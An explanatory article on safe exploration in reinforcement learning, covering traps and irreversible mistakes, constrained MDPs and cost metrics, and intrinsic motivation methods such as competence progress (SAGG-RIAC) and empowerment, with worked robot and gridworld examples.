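# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: intrinsic motivation and the early abandonment of trials

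## What is safe exploration, and why is it hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores in future. Nobody shows it the right answer, so it has to find out what its actions do by taking them. Some actions do damage, which can be permanent. Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can gather the experience it needs without doing such damage.

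### A robot and a stairwell

Suppose a wheeled robot has to learn to cross a room to a door on the far side. The floor is divided into squares, and the robot moves one square at a time in one of four directions. An open stairwell fills part of the middle of the room, and the robot starts with no information about what a stairwell is.

The *state* is everything about the robot's situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the square it occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number determined by a rule its designers wrote. Suppose it gets −1 for every move and +100 for reaching the door, so that quicker crossings score higher. A *trial* is one attempt, from the starting square until the robot reaches the door or something stops it. Researchers also call this an "episode" or, for language models, which can learn from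 repeated attempts in the same way, a "rollout".

The rule by which the learner picks an action in each state is its *policy*. To improve the policy, many methods keep an *estimated value*, or Q-value, for each action in each state: the learner's current estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking that action there. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the true quantity as

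$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\;\middle|\;s,a\right]$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy in force afterwards, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner never sees this quantity. It has an estimate that rests on past trials, and for an action it has never tried the estimate is little better than a guess.

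Suppose that in its first successful trial, the robot goes round by the wall and takes thirty moves. From then on, it rates the moves along that route higher. A route past the stairwell might take only eighteen moves, but the robot can discover this only by making moves that it rates lower. Making such moves is called *exploration*. A learner has to explore to improve on the first passable habit it finds, but if it explores all the time, it never benefits from what it has learned.

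This trade-off leaves out *traps*, states from which the learner cannot return, such as the foot of the stairs. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from examples, defines a trap slightly differently, as a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal, and gives the case of a robot that pushes an object off a table. It also notes that environments seldom label such states or attach a negative reward to them. The stairwell fits this description because the robot still receives −1 per move at the bottom, as it did on the carpet.

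Textbook versions of the problem are more forgiving. In the cliff-walking exercise from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, available in Gymnasium as *Cliff Walking*, a player crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares with a cliff along one edge. Each step earns −1 and a fall earns −100, according to R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP*. After a fall the player returns to the start, so it can fall hundreds of times and learn from it. When a real robot falls down the stairs, someone has to carry it back up and pay for any repairs.

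### Why ordinary exploration needs reversible mistakes

The simplest way to explore is at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot's preferred route runs beside the stairwell for ten squares. On each of those squares, one move in four leads over the edge, so the chance of a random fall is 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5 per cent, per move and about 22 per cent over all ten. Practice does not lower that figure as long as the route stays the same, because the random choice ignores the estimates, which may well rank the edge as the worst move. Amin and colleagues likewise object that random methods in robotics repeatedly select unsafe actions. Designers can shrink ε as training goes on, but this protects only the later trials.

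Exploration bonuses steer a learner toward the unfamiliar by adding extra reward to actions it has rarely tried, and they fade as it gains experience. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how the R-MAX algorithm gives every insufficiently known move a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere, which for the robot is +100. Stepping into the stairwell, which the robot has never done, therefore looks as good as reaching the door. R-MAX plans a route to the stairwell, whereas a random explorer would fall in only by accident. One fall may not stop R-MAX from trying again, since the bonus stays until the move counts as well known.

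Both methods work, often provably, if the environment is *ergodic*, a condition that Moldovan and Abbeel make explicit. In an ergodic environment, every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. They describe this informally as an environment where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They write that ergodicity rarely holds in interesting practical problems, although authors tend to present it as a harmless technical assumption. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash, and they expect most physical systems to break before any reasonable amount of exploration is complete.

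*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which studies a learner that can ask an adviser for help, notes that most approaches with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that numerous fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Cliff walking and nearly all training in simulators rely on the second assumption, since a reset there does no harm. Without either assumption, a successful learner may not exist, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that traps make the general problem unlearnable.

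One response is to define safety as reversibility. Moldovan and Abbeel let the learner follow an exploratory policy only if it could get home with at least a chosen probability δ when recalled at a random moment. This covers the danger the stairwell poses to the robot. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a rule forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. It would stop a robot from posting a letter, for example, because the robot can't take the letter back out of the box. The rule also misses harms that leave the robot able to get home, such as running over someone's foot.

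### Keeping harm apart from reward

A designer could subtract points for a fall, but choosing how many is hard. Suppose wheel slip causes a fall on the short route in 5 trials out of 100. The wall route scores 70 (100 for the door, minus 30 for moves), and the short route scores 82 when it succeeds. If a fall comes after about nine moves, the short route still has the higher average for any penalty below roughly 150. But a designer can work out that threshold only by knowing the 5 per cent in advance, which the robot was supposed to find out. Ray and colleagues make the general point that no formula a designer could check beforehand turns a safety requirement into the correct penalty. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop the agent from learning anything.

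Most researchers therefore use a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more *costs*, signals of harm kept separate from reward, and a limit on each. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, the learner's problem is

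$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_{i,0}+\gamma c_{i,1}+\gamma^2 c_{i,2}+\cdots\big]\le d_i\quad\text{for each } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the $i$-th of $m$ costs at that step, and $d_i$ is the limit on the total of that cost. The expectation averages over the random outcomes possible when the learner follows policy $\pi$. The robot needs only one cost, which is 1 when it goes over the edge and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, a limit of 0.01 then means at most one fall per hundred trials on average, so the designer can set the limit by deciding how many falls are tolerable.

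Because that definition limits falls only on average, the best policy can be a random mixture of routes. In the example, the robot should take the risky route in one trial out of five, because a fifth of 5 per cent is exactly 1 per cent. It uses its whole allowance of falls because falls within the limit carry no penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a ceiling on the torque in a robot arm's joints, where one breach can ruin the hardware. Such constraints are closer to what most people mean by safety, but they make learning harder. Designers often enforce them with an external filter that blocks forbidden actions.

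How a learner comes to satisfy the limit matters too. A common technique returns to the penalized reward, $r-\lambda c$, but lets the algorithm set $\lambda$. After each round of experience it applies the update $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)$, where $J_c$ is the average cost and $\alpha$ a step size, so the penalty rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The designer no longer has to guess a penalty of 150, but the algorithm raises the penalty only after the robot has fallen too often.

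### Harm during training and harm afterwards

A learner can do a lot of harm during training and still end up with a harmless policy. The formula above describes which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues point out, not how to explore while staying within the limit. Definitions of the field now usually include both. Kushwaha and colleagues require the constraints to hold during both training and deployment. So does *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, one of which puts a robot that is not waterproof on an island. The robot must reach its goal while keeping its distance from the water above zero, from the first trial on. It receives a reading of that distance at every step. A robot with a similar sensor for stairwells would have a much easier time than one that must infer the danger.

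Measurement has lagged behind the definitions. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, observe that many benchmark comparisons use only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues had proposed adding the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a long run can average away early harm. For example, if the robot falls 200 times in 10,000 trials, its average is 0.02 falls per trial, twice the limit of 0.01. If it then trains for another 30,000 trials without a fall, the average drops to 0.005, which is within the limit even though the robot has still fallen 200 times.

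Eckel and colleagues raise a different objection, that totals don't distinguish a few severe episodes from many mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in a trial, relative to the trial's length. They tested five algorithms in a small two-dimensional world where the most rewarding spot lies inside a penalised zone. At the two hardest of four levels, none settled safely in the corridor that held the best permitted position. The measure suits zones that a learner can enter and leave, but it adds nothing for a hazard like a stairwell, where a single unsafe step is already too many.

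### The problem as stated in 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought safe exploration to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. They asked how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their example was a cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Their formulation involves weighing harm against knowledge, whereas the constrained formulation sets a limit on harm that applies no matter how much the agent would learn.

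Amodei and colleagues wrote that epsilon-greedy and R-MAX make no attempt to avoid danger, and warned that more sophisticated explorers could do more harm than random ones because they pursue one coherent plan over many steps. Engineers often hard-code protections against known dangers, such as a rule that overrides a helicopter's learned controller whenever the helicopter flies too low. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, which Amodei and colleagues doubted would be true of an agent running a power grid. Still, they thought a little prior knowledge should help a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

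*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists six remedies. The learner can optimise something other than average reward, such as its worst-case reward, so that rare disasters count for more. It can start from an expert's demonstrations and deviate only slightly from them. It can make most of its mistakes in a simulator and act more cautiously in the real world. It can explore freely where even the worst action is recoverable, as a quadcopter can when it is far above the ground. If it has a model of the environment and a trusted policy, it can take only actions from which that policy could still recover, such as a dive that leaves time to pull out. Finally, a human can check the risky actions, though the learner may take too many, or act too fast, for anyone to keep up. The first remedy requires some idea of how bad the worst case is before it has happened, and the other five rely on knowledge that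 the learner did not gain from its own trials. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* argues that this dependence on prior knowledge is unavoidable wherever mistakes can be fatal.

Prior knowledge is rarely complete, though, and the robot still has to cross the room. Each trial involves two decisions. The first, made before the robot moves, is which unfamiliar squares to try and which to avoid. The reward for reaching the door gives little guidance until the robot has got there at least once, but rewards that the learner computes for itself can fill that gap. The second decision comes once the robot is moving. It may be near the edge or merely lost, and someone or something has to decide whether to end the trial.

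## How does a learner that seeks competence choose what to try?

*Intrinsic motivation* is the usual name for rewards that a learner computes for itself. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to doing something for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a child doing maths homework. Her motive is intrinsic if she enjoys the maths, but extrinsic if she does it to avoid punishment or in the hope of a good job one day, even though that hope is her own.

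For machines, they adopt a stricter test from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A reward counts as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, whatever the information is about. A reward for finding surprising situations is intrinsic because the learner only has to compare what it expected with what it got. A reward for finding food is not, because the learner must know which of its sensor readings means hunger, and an aversion to falling down stairs would fail the test for the same reason. By definition, then, a learner with purely intrinsic rewards has no reward that marks a fall as bad, and any safety it shows is a side effect of pursuing something else.

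### Knowing and being able

Oudeyer and Kaplan first sorted intrinsic rewards into types in *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007). *Knowledge-based* rewards depend on how well the learner can predict what it observes. They include rewards for novelty (events the learner estimates to be rare), prediction error, and information gain (how much an observation reduces the uncertainty of the learner's model). *Competence-based* rewards depend on how well the learner can achieve a goal it has set itself. Empowerment, a measure of how much the learner's actions determine what happens next, is a related reward that needs no chosen goal.

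The two types lead to different behaviour. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2012) gives the example of a robot with a ball. A robot that explores to improve its predictions may learn ten ways to push the ball forward, because each new combination of joint movements gives it something else to predict. A robot that picks goals for the ball is more likely to learn to push it in ten directions. The difference grows with the number of joints, since an arm with fifteen joints can reach the same spot in a huge number of ways.

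Rewarding novelty or prediction error also works poorly when there is nothing to learn. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints* (Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan, 2013) gives two examples: the link between a robot's movements and the movement of clouds, and the link between the colour of a cat and the colour of the next car to drive past. Predictions about these never improve, so a learner rewarded for its errors can go on collecting the reward for ever. The usual solution is to reward the *decrease* in error. That reward is near zero both for subjects the learner has mastered and for those where it is making no progress, so it favours subjects in between. Oudeyer and his co-authors applied this idea first to predictions and later to goals.

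### Measuring competence and its progress

A goal here is a point in a *goal space*, such as a position for a robot's hand or a square on the floor. Write $y_g$ for the goal, $y_{start}$ for the starting position, $y_f$ for the position at the end of the attempt, and $D$ for distance. In their arm experiments, Baranes and Oudeyer score an attempt as

$$C=-\frac{D(y_g,y_f)}{D(y_{start},y_g)}$$

and set the score to −1 if the hand ended up further from the goal than it began. Competence therefore runs from −1 (no closer, or worse) to 0 (on the goal). Dividing by the starting distance makes near and far goals comparable. In the general form of the method, a result within a chosen tolerance of the goal also scores 0.

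*Competence progress* is the recent change in these scores among goals of a similar kind. The algorithm takes the last $\zeta$ goals attempted in a region of the goal space, splits them into an older and a newer half, and computes

$$\text{interest}=\frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\;\sum_{\text{older half}}C\;-\;\sum_{\text{newer half}}C\;\right|$$

The vertical bars make a region equally interesting whether competence there is rising or falling. Baranes and Oudeyer did this on purpose. If part of a robot's body breaks, goals it used to reach become hard, and they want the robot to return to those goals and find out whether it can recover the skill.

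Other systems measure progress differently. In *Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (2020), the learner compares the camera image after a trial with an image of its goal and gets a 1 if they overlap and a 0 otherwise. It uses these signals to train a predictor of its own success, and it chooses goals based on how much the predicted success has improved over a fixed window. Some competence-based rewards don't use progress. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes models in which motivation is high because the probability of success is low, which would bring back the problem of the clouds.

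### How SAGG-RIAC picks a goal

Baranes and Oudeyer built competence progress into an algorithm called SAGG-RIAC, short for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It begins with the whole goal space as a single region and picks goals in it at random. Once a region has collected a fixed number of attempted goals (50 in the first arm experiments), the algorithm cuts it in two. It tries out a number of random cuts and keeps the one that maximises

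$$|R_1|\cdot|R_2|\cdot\big|\text{interest}(R_1)-\text{interest}(R_2)\big|$$

where $|R_1|$ and $|R_2|$ are the numbers of attempted goals on either side. A good cut has a lot of progress on one side, little on the other, and a fair number of attempts on both. The new regions fill up and split in their turn, so the map gets finer where the robot has been busy.

With at least two regions in place, the algorithm picks its next goal in one of three ways. In 70 per cent of cases it draws a region at random, with probability

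$$P_n=\frac{\text{interest}_n-\min_i(\text{interest}_i)}{\sum_i\big(\text{interest}_i-\min_j(\text{interest}_j)\big)}$$

and then picks any goal inside it. In 20 per cent it picks a goal anywhere in the goal space, regardless of interest. In the last 10 per cent it draws a region as before and sets a goal close to the one where it has done worst. These percentages are typical settings, which a user can change.

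For each attempt, the robot uses stored movements close to its present posture to estimate how small changes in the arm's joint angles shift the hand. It then inverts that relation to move the hand in a straight line towards the goal. If the hand strays too far from its predicted position, the robot stops and makes small random movements (20 in the first experiments) to improve the estimate before continuing. It returns to a fixed rest position after every attempt or every second one.

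Baranes and Oudeyer do specify when the arm stops trying to reach a goal. The attempt ends once the arm has used up its allowance of small movements, which is enough to travel one and a half times the straight-line distance to the goal. This wastes a lot of time in very large goal spaces, where most goals are far away and out of reach, so for those spaces they added a second rule that ends the attempt when three batches of random movements in a row have brought the hand no closer. Both rules save time, but neither depends on how dangerous the attempt is.

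After the attempt, the algorithm scores it and updates the interest of the region. To learn more from each attempt, it also scores five subgoals along the path. In some experiments it gives every position the hand passed through the highest score, as if that position had been the goal, so that it quickly learns which places the hand can reach.

### Three regions of a room

Suppose the wheeled robot uses this method to learn to drive to chosen squares. It has divided the room into three regions of equal size: open floor near the start, a cluttered area around some furniture, and a strip behind a glass partition the robot cannot pass. The table gives invented scores for the last eight goals in each region.

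| Region | Older four scores | Newer four scores | Interest | Chance of selection by interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor (mastered) | −0.1, 0, −0.1, 0 | 0, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.0125 | 7% |
| Around the furniture (improving) | −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | 0.175 | 93% |
| Behind the glass (unreachable) | −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 | 0 | 0% |

Around the furniture, the older scores add up to −3.2 and the newer ones to −1.8. Dividing the difference of 1.4 by eight gives an interest of 0.175. Behind the glass, the robot always stops against the partition with 70 per cent of the distance left, so its scores don't change and interest is zero. A learner that went where it did worst would now head for the glass, where the average over all eight goals is −0.7, compared with about −0.63 around the furniture.

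The other two ways of picking goals change the totals slightly, to about 81 goals in 100 around the furniture, 12 on the open floor and 7 behind the glass. All seven behind the glass come from the random 20 per cent. Oudeyer and colleagues instead describe the last 10 per cent of goals as going to the region with the lowest average competence. That would put about 17 goals in 100 behind the glass, so the robot would make a sixth of its trials in the place where it has never succeeded.

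### What the robots learned

Baranes and Oudeyer's main test used a simulated arm, 50 units long with 15 joints, that moved in a plane. The learner chose goals in a rectangle of 150 by 300 units. The arm could reach less than a ninth of this area, and the learner had no information about where the limits were. They compared SAGG-RIAC with picking goals at random, moving the joints at random, and their older algorithm, RIAC, which moves the joints wherever its predictions are improving fastest. After 200,000 small movements, they measured how close each learner could bring the hand to 100 reachable test points. They ran the whole experiment 15 times. SAGG-RIAC had the smallest errors, and the difference was statistically significant ($p=0.002$).

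SAGG-RIAC came first with all three arms, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the number of joints. With 7 joints, random joint movements beat random goals for most of the run, because the random goals were often points that the arm couldn't reach. With 15 and 30 joints, choosing goals, even at random, beat choosing joint movements. So part of the gain comes from having goals at all, and choosing them by progress adds to it by steering the arm away from impossible ones.

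At an early stage, the first arm chose almost all its goals in places it could not reach. The first cuts of the goal space had been crude, so some large unreachable regions contained slivers of reachable space where the arm had scored well. As the arm tried more goals in those regions and failed, its average competence there fell, and the learner treats falling competence as interesting. Baranes and Oudeyer see a benefit in these failures, which led to finer cuts between what the arm could and could not reach. Later, most goals were within reach.

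The goal space also can't be too large. SAGG-RIAC still worked when the space was about 100 times as large as the part the arm could reach, but at 400 times it did worse than random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a human still has to supply at least approximate limits. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example that nothing in the method stops a robot from trying to touch a mountain five kilometres away.

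They also tried a real arm with 8 joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20 per cent on average. Goals could be anywhere in an overhead camera's field of view, which was more than three times the area the arm could reach. From about the 57th goal onwards, the learner chose goals mostly within the arm's reach. This was a demonstration and did not compare the method with any other.

Two more simulations used robots with less predictable bodies. A four-legged robot with 12 joints had to learn which leg movements took it where. After 10,000 runs, SAGG-RIAC had covered almost twice as much range forwards and backwards as the other methods, and up to three times as much sideways. A robot with a fishing rod learned to drop its float on chosen spots on the water and reached parts of the surface that random casting missed.

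### Does following progress keep a robot out of danger?

Seeking competence keeps a robot away from some hazards, but not from those that are easy to master. Suppose part of the floor is so slippery that the robot ends up somewhere different each time it drives there. A learner rewarded for surprise would keep going back. Under SAGG-RIAC, competence on the slippery patch stays low and flat, so interest drops towards zero and the robot spends most of its trials elsewhere. Similarly, a robot that has learned how far its arm can reach stops trying for distant objects.

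But the robot has to visit a place several times to find out that it makes no progress there. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the measure of interest is meant to guide exploration but the robot has to explore to get it. They are concerned with efficiency in a world too large to sample. In a world with traps, the repeated visits are also dangerous. If each drive over the slippery patch carries a 5 per cent risk of sliding into the stairwell, the eight attempts needed to fill the window carry a risk of about 34 per cent. Even afterwards, the algorithm still chooses a fifth of its goals without regard to interest. It also assumes that the robot can return to its rest position, which it can't do from the bottom of the stairs.

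The score measures only distance. A robot that falls halfway to its goal gets −0.5, the same as one that stops halfway because its battery is flat.

Damage can even increase the learner's interest in a region. Suppose the robot in the example bends a wheel and then scores −0.5 on each of its next four goals on the open floor. The older half of the window now adds up to −0.1 and the newer half to −2.0, so interest in the open floor rises to about 0.24, above the 0.175 of the furniture. The robot goes back to the open floor and practises there with a bent wheel. Baranes and Oudeyer intended this behaviour, and it is sometimes sensible, but a person would probably have switched the robot off.

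Baranes and Oudeyer's definition of competence could account for harm. The general formula includes constraints on how the robot reaches its goal, such as energy use, and a designer could use them to lower the score of any trial that passes too close to an edge. Baranes and Oudeyer left these constraints out of both the arm and the quadruped experiments. Adding them might backfire, since a robot that strayed near the edge more and more often would show falling competence, which raises interest. Counting only improvements would fix this, but the robot would no longer go back to check on skills it had lost.

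Baranes and Oudeyer report how far the hand, body or float ended up from its goal and which areas the robot explored, but they report no counts of collisions, falls or broken parts. Apart from the 8-joint arm, the robots existed only in a simulator. It is hard to guess whether counts of damage would have favored their method. A robot that learns faster needs fewer trials, so it has fewer chances to break something. But the quadruped reached places that random movements almost never reached, and Amodei and colleagues' warning about explorers that follow a coherent plan applies to that ability.

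### Widening the range of movement step by step

Researchers with real robots usually limit in advance what the robot can do. Oudeyer and colleagues describe the Playground Experiment, in which a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a baby's play mat among toys and learned what it could do to them. Its reward was knowledge-based (progress in prediction). Its designers fixed the range of every movement beforehand and blocked its back legs so it could not walk off the mat. This is an effective safety measure, but the designers did it because they wanted a space small enough to learn in and a body like that of an infant a few months old.

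Fixed limits hold a robot back once it has learned everything inside them. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore looked for limits that loosen as the robot improves, which they call *developmental constraints*. Their model is again the human infant, who gains control of the torso and shoulder before the elbow. They added such constraints to SAGG-RIAC and called the result McSAGG-RIAC. It has a "maturational clock" $\psi$, a number that rises as the robot learns. The clock sets the permitted range $r_i$ of each joint $i$, and the radius $R$ of the area around the starting position in which the robot may choose goals:

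$$r_i=\min(\psi k_i,\;r_i^{\max}),\qquad R=\psi G$$

Here $k_i$ and $G$ are constants, and $k_i$ is larger for joints closer to the body. For instance, if $k_i$ is 10° for the shoulder and 5° for the elbow, a clock reading of 3 allows 30° at the shoulder and 15° at the elbow.

The clock moves forward when the robot has learned something and its progress is levelling off. Competence over the whole goal space must have risen in the earlier half of a recent window and must still be rising, but only slowly, in the later half. The slower the remaining progress, the larger each step forward, up to a maximum. The clock stops if competence falls, for example because the last widening made the task harder. In a trial with a 3-joint arm, the clock stopped when the arm suddenly began to receive commands every second time step instead of every third, and restarted after the arm had adapted.

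The 15-joint arm and the simulated quadruped both made smaller errors with the constraints than with plain SAGG-RIAC. For the quadruped, the difference was significant at $p=0.0055$ when both leg movements and goals were limited. Without limits, the quadruped spent many runs on goals too far away to reach, and the movements it tried for them mostly left it close to where it began.

Gradual widening looks like a form of safe exploration because the wheeled robot has had a lot of practice at steering by the time the permitted circle reaches the stairwell, so it is much less likely to go over the edge by accident. But the circle still reaches the stairwell, because the clock responds only to competence. It opens new ground when progress slows, whether or not that ground is safe. It also never runs backwards, so a bad fall can stop the circle from growing but can't shrink it.

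Growing outwards from one spot can also limit learning. If goals that the robot could master lie beyond a zone that it can't master, the circle may take too long to reach them or never reach them. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a person could point the robot to such a place and start a second circle around it.

The starting limits also have to be found. Oudeyer and colleagues wanted the quadruped's leg movements to begin within a narrow range around sensible values, but they didn't know what those values were. To find them, they first ran a whole experiment that limited the goals but not the legs, then took the leg settings the robot had used most often. That preliminary run is harmless in a simulator, but a real quadruped would have had to go through it with no limits on its legs.

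## Does seeking control keep a learner out of danger?

A learner rewarded for control over what happens next has a reason to avoid edges, because a robot that has fallen down the stairs and overturned controls very little. A reward for competence progress, the recent change in how well the learner reaches its goals, gives it no particular reason to do so. *Empowerment* measures control in bits. The learner can compute it without choosing a goal, but it needs a model of what its actions do.

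### Control in bits

For a single step, the usual definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{\omega(a\mid s)} I(S';A\mid s),\qquad I(S';A\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

Suppose an observer knows that the learner is in state $s$ and has to guess the next state, $S'$. The entropy $H(S'\mid s)$ is the observer's uncertainty before finding out which action $A$ the learner takes, and $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after finding out. The difference, $I$, is the *mutual information* between the action and the next state. It is large when the learner could bring about many different states and its choice of action determines which one occurs. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls the first condition variety and the second controllability.

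The symbol $\omega$ assigns a probability to each action, and the formula uses the $\omega$ that makes the mutual information largest. The learner doesn't have to choose its actions with this $\omega$. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes it as a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, not of the agent's policy.

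In this example, an agent on a grid can step forward, turn left or turn right. Its state is the square it occupies and the direction it faces. The table shows the calculation for three kinds of cell, with all three actions equally likely. This is the best $\omega$ on open floor, and the choice of $\omega$ makes no difference in the other two kinds of cell.

| Cell | Where the three actions lead | $H(S'\mid s)$ | $H(S'\mid A,s)$ | Empowerment |
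|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Reliably to three different states | $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Ice | To one of three states at random, whatever the action | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 bits |
| Fatal | Always to the same state | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Most floors lie between the first two rows. If each action has its intended result 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two results 10 per cent, empowerment is about 0.66 bits.

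The ice and the fatal cell both score 0, but for different reasons. On the ice many outcomes are possible but the agent can't influence which one occurs, whereas in the fatal cell only one outcome is possible. The score doesn't show that the fatal cell is worse. A robot in a moving lift with the doors shut would also score 0, though it would regain control at the next floor.

The cell in front of the lava has the maximum empowerment, 1.58 bits, because the agent can reach three distinct outcomes from it. Stepping forward leads to death, and turning leads to two other states. The agent holds back only if it also counts the empowerment of later steps, which is zero once it is dead. Salge and colleagues found a version of this problem in a world made of blocks, where an agent that could dig but not climb got credit for the squares below it, although it could never have come back up. They mention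 a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return. This is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an explorer must be able to return.

Looking several steps ahead would also help, but the computation grows quickly. Salge and colleagues' experiments used 12 actions and 15 steps, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. Their agent tried 1,000 random sequences in an exact simulation and took the logarithm of the number of different positions it reached. Counting positions works because the second entropy is 0 in a world without chance, so only the number of reachable outcomes matters.

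### An agent among lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, used empowerment as a reward in a small grid world of floor, walls, ice and lava. Lava kills the agent and ends the trial, and on ice the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent begins in the upper right corner, behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can reach a larger area in the bottom right by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

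Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty, information gain and empowerment as rewards, along with the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

The first agent was *tabular*, meaning that it kept a table of how often each action in each state had led to each next state. It used these counts to estimate transition probabilities, then calculated one-step empowerment from them with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts $\omega$ to increase the mutual information. The agent always took the action with the highest estimated value. Mantiuk and colleagues ran it five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps per run.

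The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and slid from there into the lava. In theory, the ice should stop being rewarding once the agent has learned how random it is. Mantiuk and colleagues found that in practice the reward often fails to distinguish what the agent hasn't learned yet from what is unpredictable.

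The agent rewarded only for empowerment never died, because it stayed at the start. The agent rewarded for the sum of empowerment and information explored most of the world and avoided uncontrollable ground once it had recognised the danger. It made more discoveries per death than the agent rewarded for information alone.

The table's initial values probably explain much of this. Before the agent has tried anything in a cell, the table gives every next state the same probability under every action. The empowerment formula therefore gives the cell 0 bits, the same score as ice. Unvisited cells all get this score, whether they are floor, ice or lava, and it is lower than the score of any floor the agent has already tried out. The agent probably avoided lava largely because it avoided unvisited cells of every kind.

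The empowerment half of the summed reward can't help on a first visit, because a new cell's empowerment score is 0 whether the cell is harmless or deadly. Information gain still draws the agent in. One slip may not be enough to identify ice, because Mantiuk and colleagues set the table to move quickly from its initial guess to what the agent has observed. An agent that tried each action once on the ice and happened to slide to three different squares would calculate that it had nearly 1.58 bits of control. The combined reward should therefore prevent later deaths much better than early ones.

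An agent with 200 discoveries and 10 deaths has the same ratio of discoveries to deaths as one with 20 discoveries and 1 death. The ratio is a sensible summary in a simulator, but the owner of a single robot would want to know how likely the first death is.

The second agent used DreamerV3, a program that learns a compact description of the world from images and predicts how that description will change. Searching for the best $\omega$ was impractical here, so Mantiuk and colleagues assumed that the agent picked its actions at random, which can only underestimate empowerment. They ran this agent for 1,000,000 steps. With empowerment as its reward, it explored all of its corner room but never got through the bottleneck, whereas with the other rewards it did. Combining the rewards had similar but smaller benefits compared with the tabular case.

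### The comfort zone

Mantiuk and colleagues use the term "comfort zone" for the region where an empowerment-seeking agent settles. To study it more closely, they trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In the predictable worlds, the empowerment-seeking agents moved as far as possible from walls and lava, or stayed close to where they started. In the random worlds, walls or balls could appear in the way, so standing still no longer kept options open, and the agents roamed continuously.

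They then tested the agents in new worlds with an ordinary task reward. Agents trained on empowerment did better in random worlds, and those trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable ones. So staying in a comfort zone is a handicap mainly in predictable worlds, where an agent could also explore most safely if it had a reason to.

Agents settle down in other experiments too. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated agent a supply of energy, four rooms with food in the corners, and empowerment calculated five steps ahead. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The researchers calculated its behaviour from a known model, so ignorance of the other rooms can't explain why it stayed. The middle of the room offered as much control as anywhere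 within five steps. Salge and colleagues describe the underlying question as what state would be good to be in, and an agent that has found such a state has no reason to leave it.

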